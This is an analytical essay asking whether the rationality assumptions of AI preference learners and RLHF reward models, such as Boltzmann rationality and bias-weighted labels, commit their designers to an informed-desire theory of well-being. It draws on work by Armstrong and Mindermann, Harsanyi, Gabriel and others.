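# Do the rationality assumptions of preference learners amount to an informed-desire theory of well-being?

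## How a preference learner reads choices, and three theories of well-being

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, comparisons or ratings. The language models behind chatbots learn partly in this way, from people's choices between pairs of answers. Google Maps has used the same approach to recommend routes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A preference learner produces a reward function, a numerical model of how much a person wants each outcome. An AI system can then act to bring about outcomes with high reward.

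People sometimes choose what they do not want, out of haste, habit or temptation, and a record of their choices does not show which ones were mistakes. So the learner also needs a planner, which is a model of how a person's wants lead to their choices, including their errors. Any assumption about the planner is a rationality assumption, because it determines which choices reveal what the person wants.

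A preference learner's seemingly technical rationality assumptions resemble the informed-desire theory of well-being from moral philosophy. On this theory, a person's good is the satisfaction of the desires they would have with better information and reasoning. A learner that corrects for a person's mistakes and tries to satisfy the desires that remain seems to put the theory into practice. Its designers may have committed themselves to the theory, or they may be able to defend the same assumptions on a different view of well-being. The answer depends on how the learner infers preferences and on the details of each theory.

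### From choices to a reward function

Most preference learners rely on a single formula, the Boltzmann rule. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's reward). To turn these quantities into probabilities, one divides each by their sum over all the options:

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. In between, they make more errors when two options are close in reward than when they are far apart.

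With only two options, A and B, the rule simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

and with β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Inference runs the formula backwards. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals β times the reward gap, so the learner takes the log-odds from the record of choices and divides by β.

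Developers of language models use the pairwise form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A training program then adjusts a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, until the recorded picks are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Further training teaches the language model to produce answers that score well. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that people have a latent reward function, or at least that it is reasonable to model them as if they had one.

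The formula has two standard justifications, which differ over what counts as a mistake. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes only that a person does well enough on average but falls short of the best by some margin. The distribution that adds the least further information (the one with maximum entropy) is then the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin means a lower β. In the random-utility models from economics that Rawat and Rust survey, a person always takes the best option. Their choices look random to an outsider only because each option carries an extra amount of reward that the outsider cannot see. If those extras follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the same formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model from machine learning yield the same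 behaviour in sequences of choices, so we cannot tell them apart from records of behaviour. But if the randomness is error, a person who takes the less rewarding option may have made a mistake, whereas in the economists' model nobody ever does.

The value of β raises a similar difficulty, because choices fix only the product of β and the reward gap. For a single person making one kind of choice, setting β = 1 is harmless, since it only picks the units for reward. Using the same β for different people, or for both tired and rested judgements, is a substantive assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning that the learner already knows the rewards for some choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful,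 because the learner then treats careless choices as deliberate ones.

Horter and colleagues let β vary from one comparison to the next. They assume that people have true preferences which cognitive biases can obscure, and they ask a language model to estimate how likely it is that a given pick reflects a bias. The higher the estimate, the lower the β, and a comparison with a β near zero has little effect on the reward model. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which most people judge that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method made the trained models less likely to prefer biased answers, even on data in which biased picks outnumbered sound ones three to one. But the tests used questions for which the researchers had a reference answer to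 count as unbiased, and much of what people choose in daily life has no such answer.

### Thirty nights of videos

In an invented example, a person says that they want to be asleep by eleven. On 22 of the next 30 nights they watch videos until one in the morning, and on the other eight they go to bed on time. The odds of watching are 22 to 8, or 2.75, which gives a log-odds of about 1. The 95% interval for the log-odds runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.8, and more nights would narrow it. What the log-odds implies about the person's wants depends on the planner.

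On a rational reading with β = 1, the log-odds equal the reward gap, so watching is better than sleeping by 1. A different positive β would change the size of the gap, to 2 if β is one half or to 0.5 if β is 2, but watching would still be better. On this reading, the only nights that could be slips are the eight early ones. An economist might say that the person was tired or the videos were dull on those nights, so there were no slips. This reading ignores what the person says about wanting to sleep.

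On a present-biased reading, the person gives extra weight to the moment of choice. Suppose watching brings pleasure worth 4 now and tiredness worth −6 tomorrow, and at eleven o'clock the person gives tomorrow half its weight. Watching then looks better by 4 − 3 = 1, and with β = 1 the formula predicts 22 nights in 30, as before. But if both days count equally, watching is worse by 2. This reading also fits what the person says, because in the afternoon the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future and get half weight, so watching looks worse by 1.

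The person might also reliably pick the worse option. On this anti-rational reading, β = −1, and the same log-odds mean that watching is worse by 1. This is hard to believe of anyone across a whole life, but it fits the thirty nights as well as the other readings do. Standard formulations exclude it by requiring β to be at least zero, which is itself a rationality assumption.

| Reading | Assumption about the planner | Predicted nights of watching | Reward of watching, relative to sleeping |
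|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | β = 1 | 22 of 30 | +1 |
| Present-biased | β = 1, tomorrow gets half weight | 22 of 30 | −2 |
| Anti-rational | β = −1 | 22 of 30 | −1 |

An assistant that controlled the screen would leave the videos running under the rational reading and switch them off at eleven under either of the other two.

Watching can be the better choice even for a person with present bias. The record fits any values for which the pleasure of watching minus half the next day's loss equals 1. For example, if the pleasure is 1.5 and the loss is 1, watching is better by 0.5 when both days are weighed equally. The person's stated wish to sleep by eleven is evidence against those numbers only if the learner treats it as a sincere report of what they want. That is a further assumption about how what the person says relates to what they want.

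Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people do not discount exponentially, their behaviour does not in general reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best course of action. Exponential discounting shrinks a reward by the same fraction for each further step of delay, and it is the only kind that never leads to a change of mind merely because time has passed. People seem to discount differently. In Skalse and Abate's example, the rewards are −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit afterwards, and a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. At home, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person prefers it to staying in. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

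They add that it is no longer clear what "best" means, because the plan that ranks higher at home ranks lower at the gym. The late-night case has the same ambiguity. The figure of −2 comes from weighing the two days equally, and anyone who uses it has to decide that the half weight at eleven o'clock was an error in pursuing what the person wants rather than part of what the person wants.

Researchers have described many other planners. Those in *Human irrationality* (2021) include people who misjudge the chance of an outcome according to how good it would be, people who weigh losses more heavily than gains, and people who consider only the immediate reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who do not yet know what they like and choose by an estimate of the reward that approaches the true one only over time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)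 argues that accurate inference needs such richer models, since the Boltzmann rule is only one of several plausible accounts of noisy choice. But richer models also give the learner more readings to choose between, and the thirty nights fit many of them.

### Why behaviour and simplicity do not settle the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this holds beyond small examples. They describe a person by a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation, and assume the learner knows this policy perfectly. Such a learner would gain nothing from further observation, or from asking questions if answering counts as an action. A reward function R assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R)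 is compatible with the person if p(R) is the person's actual policy, and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Conversely, for any planner capable of producing the policy, there is a reward function from which it does so. A perfect fit to behaviour is therefore no evidence, on its own, that the learner has the right planner.

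Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what a person should choose. Kang describes a larger ambiguity: even when the learner knows the planner, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the situations a person leaves and enters, and that doesn't affect behaviour. Economists deal with this by assuming they know the reward of one action in each situation, for instance by setting the reward of going to bed at zero. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is about the planner itself, and watching the person in more surroundings does not necessarily remove it.

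It can also lead to high regret, which is the difference between the reward a system could have obtained and the reward it does obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if any reward function might be the true one, then whatever a system does, its regret on some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. For example, if an assistant does not know whether watching is good or bad for its user and tosses a coin each night to decide whether to switch off the screen, it still stands to lose half of the reward at stake.

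Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this habit does not rescue the learner. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, its Kolmogorov complexity, and they construct three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate:

- An indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and merely runs through a routine.
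- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. The person dislikes everything they do, and errs every time.

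All three pairs are compatible with any policy (Lemma 6), and they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be (Proposition 7). Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a few more lines of code. If we reverse the sign of any compatible pair's reward function and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer (Proposition 8). The rational and anti-rational readings of the thirty nights are related in this way.

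The proofs of both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express simple operations, such as negating a function or finding its highest value, in little code. Armstrong and Mindermann need this condition because the length of a program depends on the language, and one could contrive a language in which the right pair takes a single character. They argue for the condition informally, and it is a mild one for languages in actual use.

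Two pairs of "comparable complexity" could still differ greatly in prior weight. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's weight, a difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. But Proposition 8 leaves open which of the two opposite pairs is shorter. That could depend on whether the programming language more easily expresses goals to maximise or costs to minimise, which has no bearing on whether someone is better off staying up. Banning the degenerate pairs by name doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest, and there are endless variations on that. They also extend the results to measures that penalise long running times, though they only sketch the proof, and for two of the three pairs it needs an extra assumption about what a planner can take as input.

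Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the pair people would judge reasonable, with a sensible account of the person's biases, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Their "informal simplicity theorem" combines this conjecture with the parts they prove. They give three reasons for it. A reasonable pair has to quantify every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. It also depends on judgements of rationality that vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person according to the order of the questions. Finally, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from errors without finding one.

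These reasons do not quite establish the conclusion. Human behaviour is very complex, so a complex pair could still be the shortest way of generating it. Any account of how behaviour arises contains information that the behaviour lacks, so the reasonable pair's extra information does not by itself make it longer than its rivals. The failed search does not settle the matter either, since physicists have not finished their search for simple laws and few people conclude that simplicity misleads them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the premise of complexity, arguing that many of a person's values serve other values, so a learner that knows a few of them can predict many more, such as the wish to avoid a catastrophe that nobody has yet faced. But this argument assumes that people's values fit together as means to ends, which is itself a rationality assumption.

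Simplicity does not single out the reasonable pair whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, a preference for simplicity steers the learner away from that pair. Otherwise, the reasonable pair is close to the minimum complexity, but so are the degenerate pairs and its own negative, and simplicity gives no principled way to choose among them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot get these from observation. The probability of a behaviour given a reward function is undefined until one assigns a probability to each planner. People often agree when they attribute wants and errors to one another, so on this argument they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

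Researchers have suggested two further sources of evidence. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards, from which the learner can infer how people's actions relate to what they want. An earlier study, for example, estimated drivers' skill from the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. This works when everyone agrees on what is undesirable. For the late-night videos, someone would have to specify what the viewer wants, or assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes about bedtime as they do when driving. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the process that produces a choice. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either because she wants the money or because she hopes to lose to an opponent she is attracted to. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently. Reading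 that reasoning in a human brain would require knowing what brain states represent, a problem they leave open.

They also liken their result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", with the reward function in place of the "ought". One can resist that comparison, because what a person wants is a fact about the person, even when behaviour alone does not reveal it. The hypothesis that someone is present-biased could likewise be ordinary psychology. It implies something about the person's good only when combined with a premise about how wants bear on well-being, and philosophers disagree about that premise.

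### Hedonism, objective lists and desires

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, as distinct from what is useful as a means and from what is morally good. Giving money to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. The usual division of theories of well-being comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division now standard but argues for a more expansive one.

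Hedonism is the view that a person's good is pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Hedonists can value friendship or success, but only for the pleasure they bring.

According to an objective-list theory, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. List theorists differ over what belongs on the list and why. Perfectionists, for instance, include whatever develops human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* records the common complaint that such theories are elitist, and the reply that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself license anyone to impose it on them.

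According to desire theories, a person's good is the satisfaction of their desires. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing comes about, whether or not the person feels content. Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how this differs from hedonism. Someone who wants to write a great novel could plug into a machine that gives them a flawless illusion of having written one. They would have the pleasure, but their desire would be unsatisfied.

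Desire theories owe much of their influence to economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists found pleasure hard to measure and to compare between people, so they turned to preferences, which choices could reveal. Many economists still draw conclusions about welfare directly from inferred preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers wanted from their purchases, then calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off. Preference learners use the same kind of evidence, so it is natural to suppose that they share the desire theory of well-being.

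Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the desire theory. All three are claims about what well-being consists in, rather than what indicates it.

The actual-desire theory counts the desires people actually have when they choose. The late-night viewer has at least two conflicting desires, one for sleep and one for the next video, so the theory needs a way to weigh them.

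The informed-desire theory counts the desires that people can form with accurate information and careful judgement about their options and circumstances. Fumagalli attaches two conditions to it. The information condition concerns how far a preference rests on accurate beliefs about the options. For example, the viewer might be wrong about how tired they will feel at work. The consistency condition concerns how well preferences fit together. One common requirement is transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both conditions can be met to different degrees. Fumagalli allows that satisfying a partly informed and somewhat inconsistent preference can still make a person better off, and that the standard may differ with the person and the choice.

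The ideal-desire theory counts the desires that a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli rejects this theory as untenable. One criticism he cites is that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that its motives might have no bearing on that person's good. As he describes them, both the informed and the ideal theories consider what the better-informed self would want for the actual person, with all their present limits. A version of the viewer who needed no sleep might want to watch all night, but would not necessarily want that for someone who has to get up at seven.

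Philosophers do not all draw the boundaries between these theories in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry uses "informed desire" for what a person would want if they knew all the non-evaluative facts, which is closer to Fumagalli's ideal version. It adds that on a genuine desire theory, getting something benefits a person only if they actually desire it. If a viewer would want an early night once informed but has no such desire now, a theory that says an early night benefits them anyway is not a desire theory. It is an objective-list theory that uses hypothetical desires to find out what belongs on the list. The viewer in the example does say that they want to be asleep by eleven, so an early night could still be good for them under this restriction. The restriction would matter more for a learner that attributed to people wants they had never expressed or felt.

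Economists mostly write about preferences and philosophers about desires. A preference compares two options, while a desire can have a single object. A reward function can represent either, so the two words are interchangeable below unless noted.

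## The case that correcting mistakes is an informed-desire theory

A learner that corrects for mistakes sets aside some of what a person chose and keeps what they would have chosen under better conditions. People who hold the informed-desire theory do much the same when they ask what is good for someone. One can turn the resemblance into an argument:

1. The learner marks some of a person's choices as mistakes.
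2. It marks them by comparing what the person chose with what they would choose if they were informed and consistent.
3. It treats the ranking that remains after correction as what is best for the person.
4. To treat that ranking as what is best for a person is to apply an informed-desire theory of well-being.
5. So the learner applies an informed-desire theory, whatever its designers say.

The designers of a preference learner may apply a theory of well-being without ever having thought about well-being. Similarly, a doctor who always prescribes whatever prolongs life seems to apply the view that longer lives are better, even if she has never stated it.

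Premise 4 is little more than the definition of the theory. Premise 1 is true of any learner whose planner allows for error, but not of one that uses the economists' random-utility model, which leaves no mistakes to correct. That learner is closer to the actual-desire theory. The main disputes are over whether the standard of comparison is an informed and consistent version of the person, and whether the corrected ranking bears on the person's good.

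### Mistaken preferences in economics

Economists proposed correcting preferences long before reward models existed. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown in the person's behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew every relevant fact, "always reasoned with the greatest possible care" and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

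Ten years later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi called these "informed preferences" and called actual preferences that disagree with them "mistaken preferences". In one of his examples, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medication B because he wrongly believes it works better than medication A. His actual preference for B is mistaken, since his informed preference is for A.

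A learner can make the same correction by arithmetic. Suppose Ron gives B a 90% chance of curing him and A a 10% chance, when the true chances are the other way round. If recovery has a reward of 1 and continued illness a reward of 0, B looks better to Ron by 0.8. A learner that knows what Ron believes can explain his request without supposing that he wants to stay ill. It then repeats the calculation with the true chances, and A comes out better by 0.8. (Ron's request would also fit a strong dislike of A, so the learner has to assume that his belief was the cause.)

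Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, defend policies that steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. They describe inferior decisions as those people would make differently with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". This is close to Harsanyi's definition, except that it requires willpower where his requires a suitable state of mind.

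Fumagalli classifies both definitions as ideal-desire theories. Whether a learner's standard is ideal or only informed depends on how much the learner corrects. If it infers a reward function from a fallible person and then maximises that function using better forecasts than the person could make, it has replaced the person's whole planner. A learner that only discounts answers showing a few known biases has a more modest standard. The argument's conclusion should therefore cover both ideal-desire and informed-desire theories, and a designer who wants to avoid the criticisms of the ideal theory has a reason to correct less.

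### Which corrections match which conditions

The informed-desire theory has an information condition and a consistency condition, and the usual technical corrections fit fairly well under one or the other. The title of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's 2016 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, includes a failure of each.

| What the learner corrects | How it does so | Condition |
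|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the options | Recalculates the choice with accurate probabilities | Information |
| Differences the person did not notice | Estimates the choice they would make with full attention | Information |
| Intransitive choices | Gives each option a single number | Consistency |
| Different answers to two wordings of one question | Favours the answer that the wording does not influence | Consistency |
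| Reversals as time passes | Gives each day the same relative weight whenever the person chooses | Consistency over time |

The information condition also appears in work that does not involve inferring a reward function. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI system should at least not worsen the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. In one of its examples, students' preferences about education rested on inaccurate folk theories and changed when researchers corrected those theories. This use of the condition is milder than Harsanyi's because the system lets people form their own preferences from better beliefs, rather than acting on a guess about what those preferences would be.

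A learner imposes transitivity even if nobody decided that it should. The ordering of numbers is transitive, so no reward function can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three preferences are equally strong and the learner sees each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same reward and treats the person's preferences as noise.

Reversals over time fit the consistency condition less well. In the afternoon, the late-night viewer judges that sleeping would be better, but at eleven o'clock judges that watching would be. Consistency requires the two judgements to agree, but the viewer could achieve that by giving up the wish for an early night. Something else has to favour the afternoon judgement, and for Sunstein and Thaler it is the clause about willpower. Harsanyi's 1992 paper discusses a drug addict who decides after careful reflection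 to quit but gives in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi counts the wish to quit as the informed preference if it is serious, as seeking medical help would show. He would have counted the wish to continue instead if the addict had chosen that after equally careful reflection.

So a preference learner needs a fuller standard than "informed and consistent". The standard must also specify which of a person's conflicting judgements counts as their own, and that does not follow from either condition. Many informed-desire theorists would accept this addition, since they already require careful judgement as well as accurate beliefs.

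### Lowering the weight of biased labels

Horter and colleagues come close to stating premise 2 themselves. They want to learn which preferences people would state "were it not for the confounding factors of the bias". They calculate the β of each comparison as follows:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the person's pick reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how steeply β falls as D rises past θ. On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. With those values, β falls from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5, so the formula is close to a hard cutoff at θ.

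Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and a fourth picks a sound one. If β is 1 for everyone, the learner scores the biased answer higher by 1.1, the log of the 3-to-1 odds. Now suppose β is 0.05 for each of the three biased picks and 0.95 for the sound one. The best fit to the same four picks then scores the sound answer higher by about 2.5, so changing the rationality assumption alone reverses the ranking.

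The estimate D depends on which answer the rater picked. A more familiar use of β would be to give less weight to raters who are tired, or to questions that most people get wrong. Horter and colleagues tried a version that based the weight only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. On the smaller dataset, the language model trained this way gave the reference answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. When the weight depended only on the chosen answer, the figure was 54.6%. The method works because it applies a standard to answers and gives raters more weight when they meet it.

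The smaller dataset, BRU, comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of error, such as neglecting base rates (40 questions) and the gambler's fallacy (20). A psychologist developed the questions with advice from a medical data expert, and people annotated the correct answers by hand.

The larger one, CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). It has 30,000 tests of 30 biases, set in 200 situations a manager might face. Each test has a control version and a treatment version, and a difference between the two answers indicates a bias. In one test for anchoring, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment version first asks whether the manager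 intends to spend more than 87%.

Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias, and reduced every question to a choice between a reference answer and a biased one. They then simulated the raters by giving each question three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the reference answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

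On unseen CogBias questions, the language model gave the reference answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untuned model and about 1.8% for models trained on the same labels with a fixed β. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones five to one, the new method still reached 53.5%. On BRU it reached 49.2%, against 9 to 10% with a fixed β. Its lead over the untuned model on BRU was not statistically significant, since the test had only 21 questions.

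These large effects depend on how well the judging model recognises a bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. The standard also comes partly from sources other than the judge. Malberg and colleagues had found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the 20 language models they tested. Horter and colleagues checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each CogBias bias, and reversed its scores where they were consistently backwards. The reference answers came from the datasets.

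This procedure is easiest to defend when a question has a correct answer. In the Linda problem, the rater is asked which description is more likely, and probability theory determines the answer regardless of what the rater wants. The budget question has no correct answer. The only requirement is that the number 87 should not affect the share of the budget a manager would spend on promotion. A manager who answers 20% to both versions meets that requirement, as does one who answers 60% to both. To get a single reference answer, Horter and colleagues took the option that scored as least biased.

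Most choices about how to live have neither kind of answer key. Sunstein and Thaler point out that patients are much more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead. A consistent patient would give the same answer to both descriptions, but consistency does not determine whether that answer should be yes or no. To apply the same method to the late-night videos, a researcher would first have to decide whether going to bed was the reference answer. Even a well-documented bias may not always be a mistake. Zhong and colleagues argue that some biases are useful shortcuts and that trying to remove them all is the wrong goal.

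### Differences that raters do not notice

People also choose badly because they miss something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with a small change to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

Here β measures how much attention the rater gives to the difference between these two answers, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer or the one on the left. R is the "deliberative reward", which Xing defines as the evaluation the principal wants the rater to apply after taking in all the relevant information. The principal is whoever commissioned the ratings, usually the developer.

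If raters split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model treats the answers as about equally good. In Xing's model, the split may instead mean that one answer has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. The two cases look the same in the data, but the second is more worrying for anyone who relies on raters to catch subtle faults.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with no defaults and three answers, whose deliberative rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The numbers below are for moderately strong preferences.

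| Pair | Difference in deliberative reward | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Raters who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Most raters pick the better answer in every pair. But rewards lie on a single scale, so the differences between them have to add up. If A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 2.4, but the observed margin is only 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model has to compromise between the three margins. When each pair appears equally often, it gives A a reward of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0. B's large margin over C lifts it above A, although A is the best answer and most raters preferred it to B.

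This complicates premise 2. The learner made the raters' choices consistent, but the result is further from what informed raters would choose than a simple count of majorities would have been. A learner designed to recover informed and consistent preferences can still fail to do so, because a correction that helps meet one condition can work against the other.

More comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem either, because Xing proves that they cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. For any rewards and any levels of attention, the model reproduces the data exactly if the default for each pair equals the observed log-odds minus attention times the reward gap. In the example, someone could insist that C has a reward of 2 and A a reward of 0, and explain A's 60% share by a default of 0.8 in A's favour. If one rules out defaults, the majority's pick shows which of two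 answers is better, though not by how much. But ruling them out is a rationality assumption, and an implausible one if raters like long or confident answers for their own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allowed planners of any kind, including absurd ones. Xing's result is more troubling in one respect, because the explanations it allows are all ordinary combinations of inattention and habit. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a related ambiguity, in which a biased user in one environment produces the same record as an unbiased user in another with rescaled rewards. It proposes manipulating rewards as a diagnostic test, which would give the learner more than a passive record. Without a test of this kind, the learner cannot observe what the informed person would choose, so its designers have to specify it.

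Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that it failed to add up in the way that A, B and C did above. Chance would produce about 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than one time in a hundred, so no single reward scale fits these votes exactly.

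The cause is less clear, because Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts can also produce cycles. If programmers favour one model and novelists another, the combined votes may be cyclic even when every voter is attentive and consistent. A learner that removed such cycles would be removing disagreement rather than correcting a mistake. The result is also somewhat fragile, since the excess is not significant (p = 0.06) when each tie counts as half a win for both models.

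### Informed preferences without a claim about well-being

Xing's definition of deliberative reward raises a further problem for the argument, because it relies on the criterion the developer wants the rater to apply. Suppose a developer asks for accurate answers, but a rater would still prefer flattering ones after learning everything relevant about them. The deliberative reward favours accuracy, because it reflects what the rater would choose if they were attentive and followed the developer's criterion. That choice may differ from what the rater would want for themselves, so using this measure doesn't commit anyone to the view that the rater's life goes better when a language model scores highly on it.

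The same is true of the experiments by Horter and colleagues. They speak of true preferences and acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but their corrected ranking orders answers to reasoning questions. Saying that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller is correct without being good for the person who says it. In both papers the learner identifies mistakes by an informed standard without assessing what is good for the rater, so premise 3 is false of them.

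Premise 3 is more plausible for a personal assistant that learns from one user and acts on that user's behalf. But even here, a designer has other options. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that an AI system could align with:

- the user's instructions
- the intentions behind the instructions
- the preferences that the user's behaviour reveals
- the preferences the user would have "if I were rational and informed"
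- the user's interests or well-being, meaning "what is best for me, objectively speaking"
- values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it

Gabriel lists informed preferences and well-being separately, and gives a reason for doing so. On Hume's view of reason, someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including one that harms them. Gabriel gives the example of someone who spends their life counting the blades of grass in a field, at the cost of their health and relationships. More information might not change their mind. An assistant that served their informed preferences would then help them count, even though this is against their interests as Gabriel understands them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which repeats the list in a slightly different form, notes that preferences may be misinformed,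 harmful or adaptive (people have learnt to want little because they have had little). Better information directly corrects only the misinformed ones.

Harsanyi would reject the separation. In his 1982 paper, he holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good for a person can only be that person's own preferences, a principle he calls preference autonomy. He thinks it makes sense to say that someone wants something bad for them only if the want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. If the grass-counter has no such conflict, Harsanyi has no grounds for calling their life bad. Gabriel's claim that informed preferences can be self-harming depends on a different measure of harm, so using it to refute the informed-desire theory would beg the question.

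But the possible truth of that theory is not enough to support premise 3, the claim that anyone whose system acts on informed preferences is already treating them as the person's good. Gabriel's list shows why this does not follow. A designer may want an assistant to respect people's authority over their own lives, including their authority to do things that are not good for them. Suppose an assistant manages its user's money and learns that the user, well informed and after careful thought, wants to give a fifth of their income to charity. The assistant can make the payments because the user wants it to, and its designers need not think that giving makes the user better off.

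Sunstein and Thaler take a third position. Their policies are meant to improve people's welfare, and they identify inferior choices by much the same test as Harsanyi. But they say in a footnote that they are not trying to take sides in reasonable disputes about what welfare is. Harsanyi, Gabriel, and Sunstein and Thaler can all describe the same corrected preferences while disagreeing about how these relate to a person's good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* differs again, arguing that preferences are informative about people's values, norms and reasons but are not themselves what an AI system should aim to satisfy.

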